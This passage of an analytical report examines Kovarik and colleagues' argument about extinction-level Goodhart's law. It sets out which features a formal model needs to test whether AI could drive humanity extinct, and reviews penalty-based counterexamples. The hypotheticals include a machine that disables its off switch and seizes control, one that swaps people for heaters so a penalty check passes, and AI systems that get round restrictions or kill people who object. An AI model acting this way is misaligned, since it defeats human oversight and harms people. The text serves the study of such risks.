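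## What a model must contain to say anything about extinction

The machine could replace villagers with heaters only because its designers had to identify people from a description that didn't mention them. The original village model avoids this problem by having its state labelled "100 people". But Kovarik and colleagues argue that a model with such labels can't help settle whether AI might drive humanity extinct, because the difficulty of describing people is one of the reasons to expect extinction. They work out what else a model would need to assess one hypothesis and one argument for it.

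### The hypothesis and its premises

Kovarik and his co-authors use the name "weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" for the hypothesis that virtually any goal would end in human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether it is true. They call it weak because it doesn't specify how much optimisation would cause extinction, or whether any AI could ever optimise that hard.

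*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, a companion post, contrasts the weak version with a "uniform" one, in which a single level of optimisation is deadly for virtually every goal. Suppose there were an endless list of goals, and the nth became deadly once an AI applied n units of optimisation. The weak version would be true because every goal has a deadly level, but the uniform version would be false because at any given level all but finitely many goals would still be safe. Proving the weak version would therefore not show that any AI we could build would be dangerous with most goals.

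The argument for the hypothesis has four premises:

- People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "human", "happy" and "alive" are hard to connect to fundamental physics.
- An imperfect goal gives an AI a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources.
- Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. An AI might also kill people to stop them from objecting.
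- Restrictions on the AI's actions would fail by default if it were powerful enough, because the real world offers many ways around them.

For example, an AI that had to maximise the number of smiling humans might do best by filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of them. The pictures themselves would be harmless, but making that many might require taking apart much of the Earth.

### What each premise requires of a model

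Kovarik and his co-authors ask what a model must include to be useful for assessing each premise, as they did with Alice's rocket.

We can't use a model to assess the premise about values if its basic elements include human concepts. For example, if an agent chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model can't show how hard it is to define either. Even a perfect simulation of the real world would fail if the people in it cared only about the value of one variable.

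The premise about disruption requires a world in which the agent can modify or dismantle almost anything. Gather Town, a virtual venue for online conferences, doesn't meet this requirement because its many parts are inert. Nor would a hypothetical copy of the whole Earth inside the shooting game Doom, with every living person controlling a character. The players would want to have fun, which is hard to define formally, but most of the scenery would be indestructible.

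Some of the model's outcomes also have to represent human extinction. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a crash could represent the captain's death, but one person's death isn't human extinction. A perfect simulation of a distant part of the universe with no humans in it also wouldn't meet this requirement.

Finally, the model must leave room for restrictions to fail. Kovarik and his co-authors accept any of four general features:

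- The world contains other agents or powerful processes that react flexibly. The board game Diplomacy qualifies if the other players are smart humans, but the characters in The Sims are too inflexible.
- The agent can copy itself.
- The restrictions are themselves part of the world that the agent acts on. Many thought experiments fail here because they assume that the AI's utility function exists somewhere outside its universe.
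- The world can behave in ways its designer didn't know about.

A model of the Earth built in Minecraft could meet the other three requirements without having any of these features.

Whatever the argument, someone must also have designed or chosen the model mainly for its accuracy, so a lucky guess doesn't count. According to the paper, a model of a world just like ours, except that nobody can build advanced AI agents, would fail this condition even if such agents turned out to be impossible, because nobody knows that today.

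These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. It would also be useful if the model were solvable. Kovarik and his co-authors call a model solvable if an outstanding team of experts could find a near-optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it was near-optimal. Simple Markov decision processes and some variants of poker are solvable, but the real world and a Newtonian simulation of it are not. Researchers can still run experiments in an unsolvable model, but they can't expect to prove rigorously what a very capable agent would do.

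Each condition seems to make a model harder to solve. The paper therefore suggests that existing scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk of extinction from AI, since the models would be too complex for proofs, and direct experiments would require building ever more powerful AI. This is plausible, but nobody has proved that a solvable model can't meet all the conditions.

### Earlier models against the conditions

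The table applies the conditions to some of the models described so far. Kovarik and his co-authors applied them only to the real world. The other verdicts are this report's, and some are debatable.

| Model | People aren't basic elements | Almost anything can be dismantled | Some outcome means extinction | Restrictions can fail | Built for accuracy | Solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The village | no | no | yes, under the global map | partly | no | yes |
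| The gridworld with a box | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four attributes | no | partly | no | no | partly | yes |
| Marklund and colleagues' special case | no | no | no | no | partly | yes |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | yes | in some worlds | in some worlds, given a map | no | partly | no |
| The Game of Life, with gliders as people | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
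| The real world | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The village is rated "partly" for restrictions because the machine can disable the off switch but can't change its own goal or list of actions. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the recommendation system can take resources from any attribute to increase another, which is much like dismantling things, but the model contains nothing beyond the four attributes.

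All the solvable models fail most of the conditions, and the two models that meet the most conditions aren't solvable. The authors would predict this, although seven hand-picked examples don't prove much. Failing the test is not a criticism of a model built for a different purpose.

These conditions are for judging the whole argument, which a sceptic may not need to do, because the argument fails if any one of its premises is false. Showing in an accurate model that simple restrictions hold against an AI of any power would refute the argument, even if the model had no state for extinction. A supporter needs all four premises to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41%, though the hypothesis could still be true for some other reason.

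Kovarik and his co-authors accept that people could divide the question into independent parts and study each in a manageable model. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) does something like this. It describes an AI agent that values both its firm's expected profit and its score on an unauthorised task. In the baseline version, the score is logarithmic in the resources the agent diverts to the task, so each further unit adds less. This is a reasonable way to study misuse of a firm's resources, which doesn't require a state in which everyone is dead. But the baseline assumes diminishing returns, so we can't use it to learn what happens when an agent's gains from taking more don't shrink.

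*Take Goodhart Seriously* instead tries to combine misspecified goals, Goodhart's law and the tendency of different goals to require similar resources into one argument. It also questions the prior assumption that training produces a model that satisfies its training objective. If this assumption is false, an AI could pursue the wrong goal even if people had specified the right one. None of the four premises covers this possibility.

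### Penalising whatever someone can write down

In *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kovarik goes further and conjectures that the hypothesis is false in any reasonably accurate model that is simple enough to analyse. Anyone who includes a catastrophe in a formal model has to describe the states that count as one, and can then use the same description to add a huge penalty to the AI's goal. In the gridworld where an agent ends humanity by stepping on a red button, the designer only has to penalise the squares with the button. A player might interpret some positions in the strategy game Civilization as human extinction, but Kovarik expects that these wouldn't be very hard to rule out either.

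Giving D, the empty village, an output score of −100 prevents extinction but not loss of control. Clearing is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −899, so the machine seizes control instead, as it did before. Any deduction larger than 1 would have been enough, because D would then score less than the 2 a year available in C.

The hypothesis concerns only extinction, so it is false for this goal even though people have permanently lost control. If the designers also give C a score of −100, the best policy is to wait, which is worth 10 when measured by output and also has the highest true value. So two penalties are enough to make the village safe.

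Now suppose the machine can replace people with heaters, and its designers detect D by checking whether the number of warm bodies is zero. Replacing everyone leaves the count at 100 and avoids both penalties. This is worth 27.1, more than waiting, so the machine does it. A modeller who has listed "100 heaters" as a separate state can penalise that too, which makes waiting the best choice again. The modeller can always match the penalties to the catastrophes because the same person writes both lists, but the designers of a real AI have to write the penalties without a list of the catastrophes.

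This argument shows that a safe goal exists and is easy to write, but not that most goals are safe. A quarter of all rankings of the village's four states put D at the top, and adding a penalty doesn't change that. Whether the hypothesis fails therefore depends on what "virtually any goal" means. Kovarik suggests considering the goals that humanity could specify if the whole Earth made this its main priority for five years, excluding trivial goals that gain nothing from more optimisation. The village is an easy counterexample by that standard, because its designers could write a safe goal in a minute.

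A model can also be easy to write down but too hard to analyse. The rules of the Game of Life fit in two sentences. If gliders stand for people, a designer can penalise every grid without a glider. But if people were patterns of billions of cells that grew and repaired themselves, perhaps nobody could write a test for whether a grid contained any, let alone work out what an optimal agent would do. Kovarik allows that the hypothesis could hold in a program that simulates anything complicated, so a Game of Life world with people like these wouldn't refute his conjecture.

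### The smallest of four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that pursuing an incomplete goal leads to ruin, which looks like a counterexample to the conjecture. In their example, a recommendation system that maximises only revenue and engagement sacrifices diversity and well-being.

Kovarik replies that the designers could have told the system to maximise the smallest of the four attributes. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, so the system would raise revenue and engagement first. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100, so the system would stop when all four reached 5. True utility, the sum of the four, would then be 20, the highest possible.

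The rule doesn't guarantee an improvement. If well-being counted ten times as much as each of the other attributes, true utility would start at 79 and fall to 65. But the rule does prevent ruin, because the system would immediately try to raise any attribute that began to collapse.

Kovarik does not dispute the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that a proxy can include only some of the attributes, whereas the new rule includes all of them. If the designers applied the rule only to revenue and engagement, the system would raise each to about 7.1 and let the other two attributes fall to zero, much as before. The assumption is sensible for real designers, who have no complete list of what they value. But the model contains such a list, so the difficulty comes from forbidding the designers to use it.

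The paper's own remedies also depend on powers that real designers may lack. One requires the system to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. In this example, that holds diversity and well-being at 7, which leaves no room to increase revenue or engagement, so the system achieves nothing. Another requires people to keep changing the proxy to cover the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. They would start with revenue and engagement, because raising an attribute from 1 uses far less of the total of 100 than raising one from 7, and they would switch the system off when all four attributes reached 5.

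This second remedy assumes that the system never wastes resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if it might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the best people can guarantee is zero improvement, by switching it off immediately. They also point out that the system must not interfere with people's ability to change its goal, which it can't do in their model because the off command always works. Kovarik and colleagues add that repeated correction can itself become a target, since an AI that people continually train on their feedback may amount to one that maximises human approval in the long run.

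### Worlds in which good outcomes are random

Kovarik's own counterexample, in which one random sequence of digits stands for utopia and all the others for extinction, avoids the penalty argument for a different reason. The model can be described in two sentences, but that description doesn't identify the utopian sequence, so a designer couldn't write down the penalty.

Similarly, a short description of the model in the theorem by Marklund and colleagues doesn't contain a short description of the catastrophe. The theorem's special case specifies how rare safe outcomes are but not which ones they are, and the designers need about 4 million bits to tell the agent enough about the safe outcomes.

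The two cases also require similar amounts of information. If Kovarik's sequences had only a million digits each, identifying the good one would take about 3.3 million bits, because each digit needs 3.3 bits and knowing some digits doesn't help identify the others. The special case needs about 4 million bits, or about 4 for each of a million unrelated groups of outcomes.

Unlike the digit sequences, the theorem allows for many good outcomes, gives a finite rather than infinite amount of information, and explains why a capable agent could do worse than an ignorant one. So it is a more serious model than the counterexample, which Kovarik calls silly. If the conjecture covered every model that someone can analyse, the theorem would be strong evidence against it, at least for catastrophes defined by low true value.

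But the conjecture covers only models that are at least somewhat accurate. The theorem assumes that values are assigned to outcomes independently, even when the outcomes are nearly identical. Human values aren't like that, and the safe proxy is so long because of this assumption. The version that groups similar outcomes still assigns values to each group independently. As it stands, the theorem is a more developed form of the counterexample and doesn't refute the conjecture.

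To refute it, someone would need a similar bound for a world in which similar futures usually have similar values and people know that some reachable futures, such as one much like today, are acceptable. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work. Whoever attempts the refutation would also need to show that the low-value outcomes involve extinction, which the paper's definition of catastrophe doesn't require.

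Four million bits would not be too many by Kovarik's standard either. If a thousand people each answered one question a minute, and each answer supplied one bit, they would finish in about 67 hours. The special case would support his hypothesis only if the numbers were much larger.

Designers who could correct failures one at a time would need even less information. Marklund and co-authors agree that people can typically patch a proxy to exclude any failure they have found. In the special case, a capable agent whose goal is unrelated to safety picks an unsafe outcome 99.9% of the time. If the designers forbade each unsafe outcome after it occurred and let the agent pick again, they would expect 999 failures before the first safe outcome. They could easily do this in a video game, but if the first failure kills everyone, nobody is left to write the patch, so the designers would have to discover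 all 999 failures in advance.

### What the absence of a proof tells us

If the hypothesis that AI could cause human extinction is false in every model simple enough for proofs, researchers would have no proof of it whether or not real AI was dangerous. Kovarik therefore disagrees with people who doubt the hypothesis because nobody has proved it in a rigorous model, despite having some sympathy with such reasoning in general.

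How much the missing proof matters depends on how likely a proof would have been if the hypothesis were true. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that the hypothesis is true of the real world, and a proof could never appear if it were false. If a true hypothesis would have had a 50% chance of being proved by now, the lack of a proof should lower the probability to 11%. If the chance would have been only 1%, the probability should fall only to 19.8%. Kovarik's conjecture, if correct, puts us close to the second case.

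A sceptic can reply that a claim no model can test deserves less confidence in the first place. This is a fair challenge to the 20%. The calculation shows only that the missing proof shouldn't change that figure much, and the figure itself still needs support. If the support is informal arguments, their premises have had less scrutiny than they would get in a proof, and a mistake could go unnoticed for years. It would be even worse if supporters dismissed every model in which the hypothesis failed as too simple, since no result could then count against it.

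The conditions offer some protection against this, because each is tied to a stated premise. A sceptic can dispute a condition or build a model that meets it. A single solvable and reasonably accurate model in which the hypothesis held would refute the conjecture.

Low confidence in the hypothesis doesn't justify confidence in safety, though. A proof that a machine behaves well in the penalised village is no more informative about real AI than a proof that it clears the original one. If simple models can't reveal the danger, they can't rule it out either, so anyone who rejects the hypothesis for lack of a rigorous model should be equally sceptical of a safety guarantee from a model that fails the same conditions.

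Kovarik and colleagues suspect that even if the danger were real, researchers in AI and computer science would probably not have found evidence of it with their usual methods. Kovarik suggests thought experiments and cautious extrapolation from well-chosen experiments instead. These can't establish what would happen at the extreme, but they can test individual premises at the levels of optimisation that today's systems reach. For example, an experiment could measure how often an agent with a slightly wrong goal takes resources it doesn't need, or whether a restriction that holds for one system still holds for a more capable one. A steady trend in either direction should change the 20% more than the lack of a theorem does.
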